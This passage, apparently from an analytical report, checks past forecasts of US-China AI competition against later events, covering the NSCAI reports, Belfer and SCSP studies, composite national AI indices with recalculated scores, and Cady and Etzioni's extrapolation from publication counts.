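| People can foresee AI's applications before its full effects on security arrive | draft | none | not borne out |
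| Five frontiers will probably define the decade's research | draft and final report | 2031 | still open |
| Breakthroughs towards more general AI are "decades away" | draft | 2041 or later | not borne out, on the draft's own description of general AI |
| AI will not belong only to big states and big firms | draft | none | borne out |
| Only a few big companies and powerful states will be able to make the biggest breakthroughs | letter | none | borne out so far |
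| Large technology firms cannot match China's resources | draft | none | not borne out |

### The forecast that China could overtake

The commission's most quoted claim changed between the January draft and the March final report. In the draft, the commissioners wrote that within a decade China "could surpass the United States as the world's AI superpower". In the final report, they wrote that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to do so, and they added a condition about current trends. In the strategy chapter, which the commission summarised online as *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, they gave China "a reasonable chance" of becoming the leading centre of AI innovation. They acknowledged that the main indexes put the United States ahead, but thought the gap was closing quickly. Schmidt and Work wrote only that they took China's ambition seriously. Journalists reported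 a stronger claim, as in the Axios headline *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021).

The draft offers little evidence for the claim. The footnote to the sentence about overtaking begins "See e.g." and cites one source, the Global AI Index, which Tortoise Media, a London news company, published in December 2019. In the preceding sentence, the commissioners described China as already an "AI peer" in some areas, citing an opinion essay that Schmidt, their own chairman, had written with Graham Allison for the Belfer Center five months earlier. The commissioners may have had better evidence, some of it classified, but they did not cite it.

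More than half of the decade has passed and American companies still have the strongest models, which is evidence against the forecast but does not settle it. The forecast's condition is a bigger problem because the commissioners never listed the trends they meant. The draft's introduction suggests some candidates: talented people were staying away from the United States, chip manufacturing had moved to East Asia, and the government had no central strategy. Chip policy soon changed, as Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022 to fund American chip factories and the October export controls followed. The commissioners had asked for both factory funding and tighter export controls.

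If China has not taken the lead in AI by 2031, the commissioners can reply that the trends changed, and the claim will never be settled. They could have avoided this by naming two or three trends and giving a number for each.

### What the commissioners expected AI to become

In the draft, the commissioners called it fortunate that AI "is not a strategic surprise". They argued that people already encountered AI every day and could anticipate how research would turn into applications before facing the full consequences for national security. Whether AI was a surprise depends on who was supposed to be surprised and by what, and members of a national commission on AI already knew that AI mattered.

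The commissioners undermined the claim about anticipating applications eleven pages later, when they wrote, "Forecasting the future of AI is difficult", and added that five years earlier few people would have predicted the latest systems for handling language. ChatGPT appeared 20 months after the final report. *Winning the Defining Contest* (Williams, 2025) describes its release and the first big wave of chip controls, a month earlier, as "two earthquakes" that rattled technology and national security policy. ChatGPT would have shaken the government less if it had anticipated the applications.

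The commissioners were better at predicting harms. They warned of AI-assisted disinformation, AI-assisted hacking and deepfakes, all of which became serious problems. But they did not foresee the kind of system that would make much of this harm easy to cause.

The commissioners missed the change in methods even though they had read about it. OpenAI had published GPT-3 eight months before the draft, and the commissioners cited the research paper twice without naming the model. The first citation supports a remark that machines could write text "almost indistinguishable from human prose". The second is in a table of current applications, which lists writing text and code from a description alongside tracking cattle and adjusting traffic lights. Another footnote says that machine learning systems learn narrow tasks, transfer badly to related problems, and need large amounts of labelled data.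 *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper they had cited, contradicted all of this by showing that GPT-3 had learned from unlabelled text and could attempt many tasks after seeing a few examples. The commissioners kept both footnotes in the final version of the chapter, *Artificial Intelligence in Context*.

The commissioners probably misclassified GPT-3 because they thought the science had matured, which it had not. They wrote, "We have entered the age of deployed AI," and quoted a 2019 article by Moore, one of their members, who thought people should now ask what AI could do for them instead of how it worked. Their practical advice on deployment was good. They called deployment "a slog even after the science is settled", and many companies have since found the same.

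### The research frontiers

The commissioners expected the next ten years of research to centre on five frontiers, which they described in most detail in the draft.

| Frontier | Route the commissioners described | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Working with people | systems that hold conversations and summarise complex material | language models do both |
| New ways of learning | fewer labels, less data, synthetic data, and neural networks combined with symbolic logic | labels matter less and synthetic data more, but developers train on far more data in total |
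| Edge computing | specialised chips that run complex models on phones and other devices | small models run on phones, but the strongest need data centres |
| Reasoning | common sense, drawn partly from structured stores of knowledge | developers got reasoning by applying reinforcement learning to language models |
| More general AI | steady progress on the other frontiers | one kind of model handles writing, programming and mathematics |

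The commissioners' list of research frontiers set good goals but mostly proposed the wrong routes to them. For reasoning, they cited Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that people had been entering by hand since the 1980s. For learning, they expected new methods to reduce "dependence on vast data sets", but developers instead trained models on even larger data sets without labels. The list omitted the simplest route, which was to build the same kind of model with much more computing power. Schmidt and Work came closer in their letter, where they wrote that the need for computing power and data was "soaring at the cutting edge". The ten-year period is not over, and systems that pair a language model with a program that checks mathematical proofs could arguably be the hybrids the commissioners had in mind.

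They were least cautious about general AI. They wrote that people learn without labelled examples, carry skills from one task to another and reason with common-sense knowledge, and that machines able to do the same would need breakthroughs that were "decades away and in no way guaranteed". Language models did the first two within about two years of the draft, and GPT-3 had arguably already begun to. By a stricter definition, such as matching people at every mental task, it is too early to judge the forecast.

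In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to monitor relations with China, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). Less than four years earlier, a different commission had put that goal decades away. The later commission's urgency is weak evidence about the technology, but the change shows that such panels' judgments about timing are worth little.

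### Big states, big firms and money

In the draft, the commissioners expected AI to spread beyond "big states and big tech" thanks to open-source software, cheap cloud computing and methods that need less data. Schmidt and Work then worried in their letter that only a few big companies and powerful states would have the resources for the biggest breakthroughs. The two statements are consistent because the draft was about using AI and the letter was about advancing it. Both have held up well. Anyone with the right hardware can now run a capable open-weight model, while nearly all the strongest models come from a few American and Chinese companies.

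The commissioners did not foresee that Chinese companies would do most of the sharing. In the draft, they called "the open exchange of ideas" a pillar of American innovation and described China as extracting knowledge from abroad through espionage, recruitment and investment. Five years later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) reports that most of China's leading AI companies publish model details openly and sell access at a steep discount, while the best American models remain proprietary and slightly ahead.

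The commissioners also wrote in the draft that even large technology firms "cannot be expected to compete with the resources of China" or to make the investments America would need to stay ahead. They used this claim, which events later contradicted outright, to argue for a larger government role. The sentence is absent from the final report's executive summary, from the letter and from the online summary of the strategy chapter. In that online summary, the commissioners complained instead that the government "deploys few resources relative to commercial investment", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies were short of money.

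They still wanted the government to spend much more, and in the executive summary they asked it to double its non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. That is four doublings of the $2 billion a year the White House had promised. Schmidt repeated the $32 billion figure in public, according to the South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*, but Congress never provided close to that amount.

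Companies spent the money instead. In October 2026 Fortune, in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*, reported the year's capital spending plans: about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. The total is roughly $740 billion, 23 times the annual budget the commissioners had requested for 2026. It is also about three times the nearly $250 billion that China spent on all its industrial policies in 2019, according to an estimate that Schmidt's next organisation quoted in 2022. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan cited reports of about $650 billion in spending by big American technology companies in 2026 and of a plan by Alibaba to spend somewhat more than $50 billion over several years.

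These comparisons are rough, because capital spending includes warehouses and offices, and a dollar buys more construction in China. But no plausible correction would make the claim true. In fairness to the commissioners, the four companies were spending far less in early 2021, and hardly anyone expected such growth.

Private spending did not achieve everything the commissioners wanted from public spending. One aim was to give universities and small companies computing power that only the largest firms could afford, and the commissioners recommended a national research infrastructure to provide it. Corporate data centres do little to meet that need. Private spending also did not give the United States a lead of several years. Some American officials blame distillation for the lack of such a lead, but according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, distillation can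 improve models only to a limited extent, and Chinese laboratories have published innovations that American researchers recognise.

The commissioners were most accurate about hardware. Schmidt and Work warned that a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made the vast majority of cutting-edge chips. The commissioners wanted America to stay at least two generations ahead in chipmaking. Advanced chips did become the scarce resource. The commissioners' concern about chips was based on supply chains and Taiwan, so it did not depend on their view of how AI would develop.

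### Belfer's *The Great Tech Rivalry*

Nine months after the final report, *The Great Tech Rivalry* (Allison, Klyman and colleagues, 2021) compared the two countries in AI and five other technologies for the Belfer Center. It used more kinds of evidence on AI than the commissioners had: product markets, company valuations, papers, patents and international competitions. It concluded that China had become, in Schmidt's phrase, a "full-spectrum peer competitor".

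Most of their evidence concerned consumer products. iFlytek, a Chinese voice recognition company, had 700 million users, almost twice as many as Apple's Siri, and WechatPay had 900 million users in China, compared with Apple Pay's 44 million in the United States. They argued that mobile payments create a "treasure trove" of data for further AI products, and that data had made China the Saudi Arabia of the century. The commissioners had similarly argued in the draft that users generate data, data improve algorithms and better algorithms attract users, until a few platforms dominate. According to Axios, Schmidt had told reporters that China's five-year lead in e-commerce and payments was "a very big deal". But language models made little use of payment records, and DeepSeek has no payments business.

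Other evidence in the paper was weak for different reasons. Allison and colleagues wrote that Chinese start-ups received half of the world's AI venture capital in 2018, but the article they cited appeared in February of that year and covered 2017, so the figure was four years old when they published. They counted medals in a programming contest for secondary school students, 88 golds for China and 55 for the United States, although such medals are weak evidence of the strength of a country's laboratories. They also quoted a former Air Force software chief's view that China's victory in AI was "already a done deal". A year later ChatGPT appeared, and no Chinese company had a comparable product. Their pages on AI do not discuss GPT-3 or large language models, although GPT-3 had come out 18 months earlier.

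Yet Allison and colleagues ended with the best forecast in this group of documents, one that named the assumption on which the answer depends. If the next decade was "an era of implementation", they wrote, China would have the advantage, and if the biggest advances came from leaps in algorithms and hardware, the United States would. The advances of the following years did come mainly from new kinds of models running on better chips, and American companies led, so that half of the forecast is *borne out*. The half about implementation is *still open*, since nobody has seen a decade in which algorithms stopped improving. In *Two Loops*, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes a Chinese approach that depends on widespread adoption and steady improvement. Allison and colleagues did not say which half they thought more likely, and nearly all the evidence they chose was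 about implementation.

### The Special Competitive Studies Project

After the NSCAI closed in 2021, Schmidt and Work continued in a privately funded successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), with Schmidt as board chair and Work as a board member. The SCSP's *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness*, published in September 2022, judged that the United States had "a small lead" in AI, with China "catching up quickly". It based this on "a broad assessment of data, trends, and expert views" and acknowledged that such gaps are hard to assess. Two months later, ChatGPT made the American lead in language models widely visible. The judgment is too vague to score, because "small" could mean three months or two years.

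In 2022 the SCSP listed AI, chips and 5G mobile networks, under the heading "A Story of Strategic Surprise", as fields in which America had come close to losing control. Twenty months earlier, many of the same people had said AI was no surprise. They would probably say that in 2021 they meant the technology was visible in advance, and in 2022 that the government had failed to react to China's 2017 plan. Even so, both documents used their claims about surprise to argue for urgent action.

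The SCSP also mentioned "a long history of misguided anxiety in American life" about whether a free society could compete with central planning. That history weakens much of the SCSP's own case. If earlier panels often overrated a centrally planned rival, forecasters and readers should have less confidence in the next panel that rates one highly. The SCSP used the sentence to encourage Americans and then returned to its warnings.

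Neither the former commissioners nor Allison and colleagues appear to have scored their own forecasts. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) has published newer assessments, but these replace the old judgments without examining them. Its *Gaps Analysis 2025 Report* (2025) found that the United States led in innovation while China excelled at bringing products to market, and traced its call for regular comparisons back to the NSCAI. A later SCSP overview, *Artificial Intelligence*, told readers to watch for new ways of training models, by which it meant networks that spread the work over many organisations' chips. It also said that a more general form of AI was "on the horizon", but did not comment on the large change from "decades away".

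### One circle of sources

Four documents that appeared to agree by late 2022 were far from independent: the 2020 essay by Allison and Schmidt, the NSCAI's reports, *The Great Tech Rivalry* and the SCSP's book-length study. The commissioners cited the essay in their draft. In *The Great Tech Rivalry*, Allison and colleagues took the phrase "full-spectrum peer competitor" from Schmidt, citing the same essay, and quoted the commission's overtaking claim. They thanked Schmidt as an outside reviewer and listed him first among their main sources on AI. Matheny, the commission and CSET followed, so the first four of the six entries were tied to the commission or its members. Schmidt then chaired the SCSP.

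The four documents therefore provide little more evidence for their shared judgment than one would, though the judgment may still be true. A reader who treated each as independent confirmation would have become far too confident in it.

### The authors' interests

Critics objected early to the choice of commissioners. Fortune (2019) noted that Schmidt's commission included the chief executives of technology companies and that its interim report mentioned China more than 50 times. The next year, critics also objected to Schmidt's investments and his Alphabet shares. The commission's recommendations strengthen these objections. In the executive summary, the commissioners asked the government to build research infrastructure that included "cloud computing resources" and to help companies by "creating markets for AI". Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell cloud computing, and each had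 a senior executive on the commission.

Institutions have interests too. Leaders of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) called competition its "organizing principle," and an organisation with that principle is unlikely to conclude that the contest matters less than people think. SCSP was also open about wanting to persuade. Its *Vision for Competitiveness* (2023) recalls NSC-68, the secret 1950 paper that pressed for a tougher American policy towards the Soviet Union. It quotes Dean Acheson, then secretary of state, who said the paper's purpose was to "so bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" that the president could make a decision and officials would carry it out.

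In reply, the commissioners stressed that Congress and the executive branch had chosen them from both parties, and that they had opened their meetings and drafts to the public. The SCSP's leaders described their project as privately funded but "publicly minded and staunchly nonpartisan". These answers deal with party politics and secrecy more than with money. A better defence is that few people outside these companies knew how advanced AI worked, so a commission without company insiders would have known less. The commissioners also made some proposals that did not favour their employers, such as spending public money to help universities and small companies compete with the largest firms.

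As a rough test, errors caused by the commissioners' interests should lean towards more alarm and more public spending. The claim that large companies could not match China's resources fits that pattern, and interests explain part of the exaggeration about China. The mistake about GPT-3 does not fit. Microsoft had licensed GPT-3 from OpenAI four months before the draft, and Horvitz was one of Microsoft's most senior scientists, so a commission that served its members' employers would have given language models more emphasis. The commissioners probably missed the change of method because they had formed their view of AI a few years earlier.

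### What agreement among experts can show

A signature on a panel's report is limited evidence that the member agrees with its forecast. The Council on Foreign Relations, which publishes task force reports, states in *U.S. Economic Security* (2025) that joining a consensus means endorsing "the general policy thrust and judgments", without necessarily accepting every finding. Being consulted is even weaker evidence. Staff of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) met more than 225 experts for their 2022 study, but warned that not all of them might endorse it. One SCSP panel wrote in *Harnessing the New Geometry of Innovation* (2023) that its work was "not a consensus document" of everyone who had helped.

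The need for agreement also affects the wording. Fifteen people can all accept that China has "a reasonable chance" of overtaking, whether they privately put the chance at 15 per cent or 60 per cent, and can all accept "if current trends do not change" without agreeing which trends matter. A unanimous vote hides the disagreement most useful to a forecaster, which the commission could easily have revealed by asking each member to write down a probability before the discussion began.

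Commissions are more reliable about governments than about technology. The NSCAI's members knew from experience how slowly the Pentagon hired programmers and bought software. Their 2021 recommendations also gave some indication of what Washington would do next, particularly on chips. Schmidt and Work suggested perhaps $35 billion for chipmaking, and Congress provided about $50 billion the following year. The commissioners asked for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and the government imposed them in October 2022. However, they did not get the research budget they wanted, and the White House never created the Technology Competitiveness Council that they wanted the vice president to lead.

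## Composite indices of national AI strength

A composite index combines many measurements of a country into one score. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence cited one when it warned that China could overtake the United States, and newspapers report new editions as league tables. The best known are the Center for Data Innovation's comparisons of 2019 and 2021, Tortoise Media's Global AI Index and Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool. Each new edition correctly ranked the United States first and China second. The scores were much less accurate about the size of the American lead, and the gap on Stanford's index grew while Chinese models were catching up.

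### How an index turns counts into a score

Castro, McLaughlin and Chivot (2019), in *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, compared China, the European Union and the United States for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank. They chose 30 indicators, such as the number of AI start-ups, and split 100 points among them as weights. They then divided each indicator's points among the three regions according to their shares, and added up each region's points.

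The 2021 update of *Who Is Winning the AI Race* (Castro and McLaughlin, 2021) illustrated the scoring with supercomputers. Of the world's 500 fastest machines, China had 214, the United States 113 and the EU 91, for a total of 418. The indicator's 2 points were divided in proportion to these counts, so China received 1.02 points (214/418 × 2), the United States 0.54 and the EU 0.44.

Where Castro and colleagues lacked comparable numbers, they ranked the regions and divided the points among them in a 3:2:1 ratio, which flattened large differences. For example, more than 15 million Americans had bought genetic testing kits by 2017, about 50 times as many as in China (300,000), but the United States received 1.0 point on the genetic data indicator and China received 0.7.

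The 2021 scores by category were as follows. The columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Category | Points available | United States | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development (funding, firms, patents) | 25 | 15.5 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| Data | 25 | 8.0 | 11.6 | 5.3 |
| Talent | 15 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| Research | 15 | 7.2 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Hardware | 10 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Adoption | 10 | 1.0 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
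| Total | 100 | 44.6 | 32.0 | 23.3 |

In 2019 the totals had been 44.2 for the United States, 32.3 for China and 23.5 for the EU. The American lead over China had grown from 11.9 points to 12.6. Yet Castro and McLaughlin wrote that, without significant policy changes, China would probably "eventually close the gap". In the press release for the update, *EU Drops Behind in the Global AI Race*, Castro said China was "getting closer to the United States".

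One indicator, private funding of AI firms, explains the contradiction. It was worth 5 points. The 2019 report combined funding from 2017 and 2018, when Chinese firms raised $13.5 billion and American firms $16.9 billion. The update used only 2019, after China's venture capital boom had faded, when Chinese firms raised $5.6 billion and American firms $14.3 billion. China's score on this indicator fell from 2.0 to 1.2 while the American score rose from 2.5 to 3.1, which widened the gap by about 1.4 points. All the other changes combined narrowed it by about 0.7.

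Castro and McLaughlin instead based their forecast on the fact that China had gained on the United States, or extended a lead, in more than half of the updated indicators. This count weights all indicators equally, although the index's weights were meant to reflect which ones mattered most. Castro and McLaughlin had some reason not to rely on the total, since one bad year for Chinese investors had moved it. But if one volatile indicator can reverse an index's trend within 17 months, the trend is weak evidence about the next decade.

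### The assumption that data decides the contest

Castro and colleagues set the weights by judging each indicator's "relative importance in determining national AI development success". They gave data 25 points and hardware 10, reasoning that many AI systems of the time needed large datasets to become accurate.

In *Who Is Winning the AI Race?*, the Center for Data Innovation acknowledged that there was no straightforward way to measure a country's useful data, so it mostly measured how much people did online. Mobile payments were worth 3 points. In the 2021 update, China had 577 million users, the United States 64 million and the EU 52 million, which gave China 2.5 points. China scored 2.3 points for the whole hardware category, including chip firms and supercomputers, so mobile payments added more to its total than hardware did.

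China's population also raised its adoption score, because Castro and colleagues multiplied the share of firms using AI, taken from a 2018 survey, by the number of workers. Data and adoption together accounted for 19.3 of China's 32.0 points. When Castro and McLaughlin divided every indicator by the size of the workforce, China dropped to third place with 17.8 points, behind the United States with 58.0 and the EU with 24.2.

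The data indicator with the most weight, at 5 points, was "regulatory barriers", which ranked the regions by how little their laws restricted data collection. China came first. The think tank had a policy interest in this indicator, since Castro and McLaughlin also urged Congress not to let privacy law limit data collection. The three regions rank the same on data without it, as Castro and colleagues pointed out, but China received half of its 5 points.

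Castro and colleagues even expected China's data advantage to grow. Chinese companies had built "super apps" that handled taxis, meals and hotels, and the ride-hailing company Didi had bought petrol stations and repair shops, which would yield more records. Such records helped little with language models, which were trained on text, much of it in English, that companies in any country could collect. Castro and colleagues also noted that Facebook had more than 2 billion users and WeChat 1.1 billion, but their indicators counted users by where they lived, so Facebook's foreign users added nothing to the American score.

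Castro and McLaughlin noticed the growing need for computing power. They reported that the amount used to train the largest AI systems had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. At that rate, it would have grown 32-fold in the 17 months between the two reports. They still left hardware at 10 points, because they kept nearly all the old weights so that readers could compare the two editions. Fixed weights go out of date when the method of building AI changes, but revising them makes old and new scores incomparable.

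### Recalculating the hardware score

The choice of indicators mattered as much as the weight. Two of the five hardware indicators, worth 4 of the 10 points, were the number and total performance of supercomputers on the Top500 list. These are mostly general scientific machines, whereas developers train language models on clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Japan, for example, had the world's fastest supercomputer and over 24 per cent of the list's total performance in 2020, but Epoch AI found that by May 2025 it played only a marginal role in AI clusters.

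Epoch estimated that the United States then had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China 15 per cent. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from a Japanese bank, puts the EU below 5 per cent. These figures can replace the two supercomputer indicators. If the EU's share is taken as 5 per cent, the three shares add up to 95 per cent. Dividing the 4 points in proportion gives the United States 3.16 (4 × 75/95), China 0.63 and the EU 0.21. The other three hardware indicators are unchanged.

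| Version of the 2021 index | United States | China | EU | American lead over China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware category as published | 6.3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Hardware category with AI clusters | 8.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 6.9 |
| Total as published | 44.6 | 32.0 | 23.3 | 12.6 |
| Total with AI clusters | 46.4 | 30.9 | 22.6 | 15.5 |
| Total with AI clusters, hardware worth 25 points and data 10 | 53.8 | 25.7 | 20.5 | 28.1 |

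China's hardware score falls by almost half, but its total changes by only about a point because hardware carried so little weight. Swapping the weights of data and hardware more than doubles the published American lead.

This calculation shows how sensitive the score is, but not what the 2021 index would have shown at the time, because it uses figures from 2025, after American export controls had cut China's supply of chips. The figures are also rough. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, its data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, and a cluster's location does not determine who uses it, since customers elsewhere can rent it through the cloud.

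The corrected index better describes what language models require, but it would have been a worse forecast. Someone who knew in 2021 that AI chips would become the scarce resource, and adjusted the weights accordingly, would have expected the United States to pull far ahead. Chinese models instead stayed only months behind on average. Chinese developers needed much less hardware to stay close than American developers needed to lead, partly because they could use published methods and distillation.

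China's lead over Europe also came partly from the data category. If that category is removed and the remaining scores are rescaled to 100, China has 27 points and the EU 24. The index ranked the two correctly, since China's models were far ahead of Europe's by 2026, but it relied partly on the mistaken assumption that payment and broadband users were a good reason to rate China far above Europe.

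The United States' first place, however, hardly depended on the weights. China would have drawn level only if data had counted for 60 of the 100 points. A reader of the 2021 report could safely have trusted the order at the top while ignoring the size of the gap.

### Tortoise's Global AI Index

Tortoise's first index, from December 2019, covered 54 countries. The South China Morning Post's *Second-place China to overtake the US in global AI race* reported the accompanying forecast that China would pass the United States in five to ten years "on its current trajectory".

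The evidence for this trajectory was thin. Tortoise's indicators covered 12 months, so there were no past scores from which to project a trend. The article's main evidence for China's rise was that China had promised $22 billion of the more than $35 billion that governments had pledged for AI over the next decade. Private spending later far exceeded both these sums and the budget that the American commissioners had requested.

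The index later grew to 122 indicators of implementation, innovation and investment, according to Raconteur's *The race for ai supremacy*. Tortoise gives the leading country 100 and scores the others relative to it. The 2023 edition covered the surge of generative AI after ChatGPT, and according to *AI arms race*, a news report on that edition, the United States led by a wide margin, especially in commercial investment. The fifth edition came out in September 2024 (Security Informed, 2024). It covered 83 countries and combined a country's total capacity with its capacity relative to population and economy. Coughlin's *The world's AI superpowers ranked* gives the scores as 100 for the United States, 54 for China, 32 for Singapore and 30 for the United Kingdom.

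DeepSeek released R1 four months later. China's score of 54, against 100 for the United States, did not indicate that this was possible, and a reader could easily have taken it to mean that Chinese AI was about half as good as American AI.

### Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool

Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, scored 36 countries on 42 indicators in eight groups, or pillars. They put every indicator on a scale from 0 to 100 with the formula

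100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value).

The best country on an indicator gets 100 and the worst gets 0. In 2023 American private investment in AI was $67.22 billion and China's was $7.76 billion, so China scored roughly 12. If American investors had invested twice as much, China's score would have dropped to about 6 with no change in China's own investment.

Four senior members of Stanford's team each set weights for the indicators and pillars, and the median became the default. Some of the resulting weights are odd. A country's number of notable machine learning models counts for 3.7 per cent of its total score, the same as its median internet download speed, while publications and citations count for nearly 12 per cent. The infrastructure pillar includes the same Top500 list that the Center for Data Innovation had used, and a measure of semiconductor exports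 whose definition lists diodes, transistors and light-sensitive devices, a category that includes solar cells. Fattorini and colleagues called infrastructure "critical" but lowered its weight because they lacked data on such things as data centres. The weight therefore partly reflected what data were available, and data were missing for the resource that mattered most for language models.

Stanford HAI's tool for ranking countries in AI gave the United States a score of 70.06 for 2023 and China 40.17. *Global AI Power Rankings*, which announced the tool, called China "a distant second". The tool came out in November 2024 with year-old data, three months before US and Chinese models nearly tied on Arena.

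The next edition's scores diverged further from model performance. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* and NDTV's *India Ranks 3rd In AI Competitiveness After US And China* both report scores of 78.60 for the United States and 36.95 for China in 2025, so the gap grew from 30 points to 42. The same Stanford institute's 2026 annual report exaggerated in the other direction when it called the performance gap "effectively closed", but it was describing what the best models could do, while the index mostly reflects money, papers and institutions.

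According to Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026), White House economists reported in early 2026 that private AI investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, and that the United States had about 74 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. They still judged the difference between the two countries' best models to be "relatively small".

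Fattorini and colleagues also calculated scores for earlier years, in which China ranked first in 2017 and the United States overtook it in 2018. This lends some support to American alarm in 2017. But that was also the only year from 2016 to 2018 in which Chinese AI start-ups raised more than American ones, according to the Center for Data Innovation, so the warnings probably coincided with the peak of a funding boom.

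Some results are implausible. On the tool's measure of economic competitiveness, China scored 27.09 and Luxembourg 26.25. Several of its indicators are rates, such as the proportion of LinkedIn members who work in AI, which favour small, rich countries. Luxembourg ranked first in the world on the whole index per head of population. Fattorini and colleagues warn that the ranking depends heavily on the weights, and they let users change the weights with sliders. All their data are public, whereas Tortoise's are not.

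### Whether an index only describes the present

Defenders of these indices usually say that they measure where countries stand and do not predict the future. Castro and McLaughlin wrote that their purpose was "to assess the current state of AI development". If an index does only that, it should not be faulted for failing to anticipate DeepSeek.

The defence is weak for the Center for Data Innovation, partly because its data were not very current. The talent and adoption figures in the 2021 update all dated from 2017 and 2018. The patent indicators, worth 8 points, covered 1960 to 2018, so the American lead on highly cited patents, 28,031 to 691, included inventions from long before modern neural networks.

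The weights are a bigger problem, because weighting an indicator by its importance in "determining" success is a forecast of what will cause success, even if no date is attached. Giving data 25 points and hardware 10 implied that data would matter more than hardware as AI developed. The builders also made explicit predictions, which can be checked against what happened.

| Claim | Source | Due | Mark |
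|---|---|---|---|
| The order of the three regions "could change in coming years" | Castro and colleagues | none | too vague to score |
| China will probably close the gap "eventually", without significant policy changes | Castro and McLaughlin | none | too vague to score |
| The EU will probably stay behind both, under the same condition | Castro and McLaughlin | none | borne out so far |
| China passes the US "on its current trajectory" | Tortoise, in the South China Morning Post | December 2024 to December 2029 | still open |

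The forecast about China can't be proved wrong because it gives no date, only "eventually". It is also hard to test because it depended on US policy, which did change in 2022, with chip subsidies and export controls, but mostly not in the ways that Castro and McLaughlin recommended. Their forecast about Europe is easier to judge. They had asked the EU to make its rules friendlier to innovation. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, and no European model has ranked near the top since.

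Tortoise's forecast is the most useful of the four because it gives dates. Seven of its ten years have passed. China had barely more than half the American score on Tortoise's own scale in 2024, so by that measure the early end of the forecast range was wrong.

Stanford's team has the best defence, because it made no dated forecast and defined vibrancy as the "level of activity, development, and impact of AI technologies within a country", which does not require the country to have the best models. But the team also offered the tool to policymakers choosing investments and to companies deciding where to put resources. Those users want to know about the next few years, and they cannot tell from the scores how many points correspond to a lead of a month or a year.

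### An index from 2025

In *Quantifying the AI Gap*, Li and Yin (2025) tried to fix some of these faults. Instead of scaling each indicator between the highest and lowest country, they fixed the top and bottom of the scale in advance, using international benchmarks or policy goals. A country's score therefore changes only when its own indicators change. They also dropped the data volume category and added one for technical performance, worth 15 per cent, to capture the strength of leading models. The United States scored 68.1 points and China 59.4.

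| Index | Published | United States | China | China's score as a share of the American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castro and colleagues | August 2019 | 44.2 | 32.3 | 73% |
| Castro and McLaughlin | January 2021 | 44.6 | 32.0 | 72% |
| Tortoise, in Coughlin | September 2024 | 100 | 54 | 54% |
| Fattorini and colleagues | November 2024 | 70.06 | 40.17 | 57% |
| Li and Yin | October 2025 | 68.1 | 59.4 | 87% |
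| Stanford's tool, in Outlook Business | late 2025 | 78.60 | 36.95 | 47% |

The last column is only a rough comparison, because the scales have different zero points. Even so, two indices published within a few months of each other put China at 87 per cent and 47 per cent of the American level. This spread supports the warning in *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025), a Federal Reserve note, that weighting and aggregation can hide important differences between countries. The note sets the main measures side by side instead of adding them up.

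Li and Yin's smaller gap is closer to the one that tests of models show, but the American lead of 8.7 points comes mainly from two categories, policy and governance (8.9 against 5.3) and industry and economy (14.8 against 11.2). The United States led on governance partly because its federal and state governments had taken more action on AI legislation, which does little to explain who builds the best models. China led on social impact, 7.0 to 4.1, partly because of mobile payments, which had counted as data in 2019.

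Li and Yin's index has no category for computing power, and none of the data sources they list covers chips. As evidence of technical performance, they cite a count of notable models in 2024, 40 American and 15 Chinese. Such a count does not show how strong any single release is, such as DeepSeek's. Li and Yin acknowledge that their index does not fully capture the 2024 surge in foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models.

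## Extrapolation from publication counts

Composite indices treated research papers as one measure among many. In March 2019, Cady and Etzioni of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence used papers alone to make the most precise forecast of the period. Their paper, *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, gave three dates by which China would pass the United States in highly cited work, and later counts mostly support all three. American companies still had the strongest language models throughout the period, so the forecast was a poor guide to which country would lead in building them.

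### How Cady and Etzioni drew their line

One study took more than two million AI papers published up to the end of 2018 from the Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of scholarly literature. It ranked each year's papers by citations and counted how many of the most-cited ones came from each country. The American share of the top 10% fell from 47% in 1982 to 29% in 2018, while China's rose to 26.5%. The study then fitted a straight line to the last five years of each country's share and extended the lines until they crossed. It forecast that China would pass the United States in the top 50% in 2019, the top 10% in 2020 and the top 1% by 2025, "if current trends continue", a condition that shorter versions of the forecast leave out.

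Cady and Etzioni used rules of thumb to assign papers to countries. They classed an institution as American if its web address ended in .com or .edu, and as Chinese if the address ended in .cn or .hk or if its name contained "China", "Chinese" or one of 11 city names. The list of cities mistakenly included Tsinghua, which is a university. They counted a paper for a country if any of its authors worked there, so joint papers counted for both countries.

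These rules classified Alibaba as American because of its .com address. They also excluded American government laboratories and the Allen Institute itself, which has a .org address, from the American count. Cady and Etzioni acknowledged the Alibaba problem but thought it small, because fewer than 2% of Chinese papers and 5.2% of American ones had any author at a .com address.

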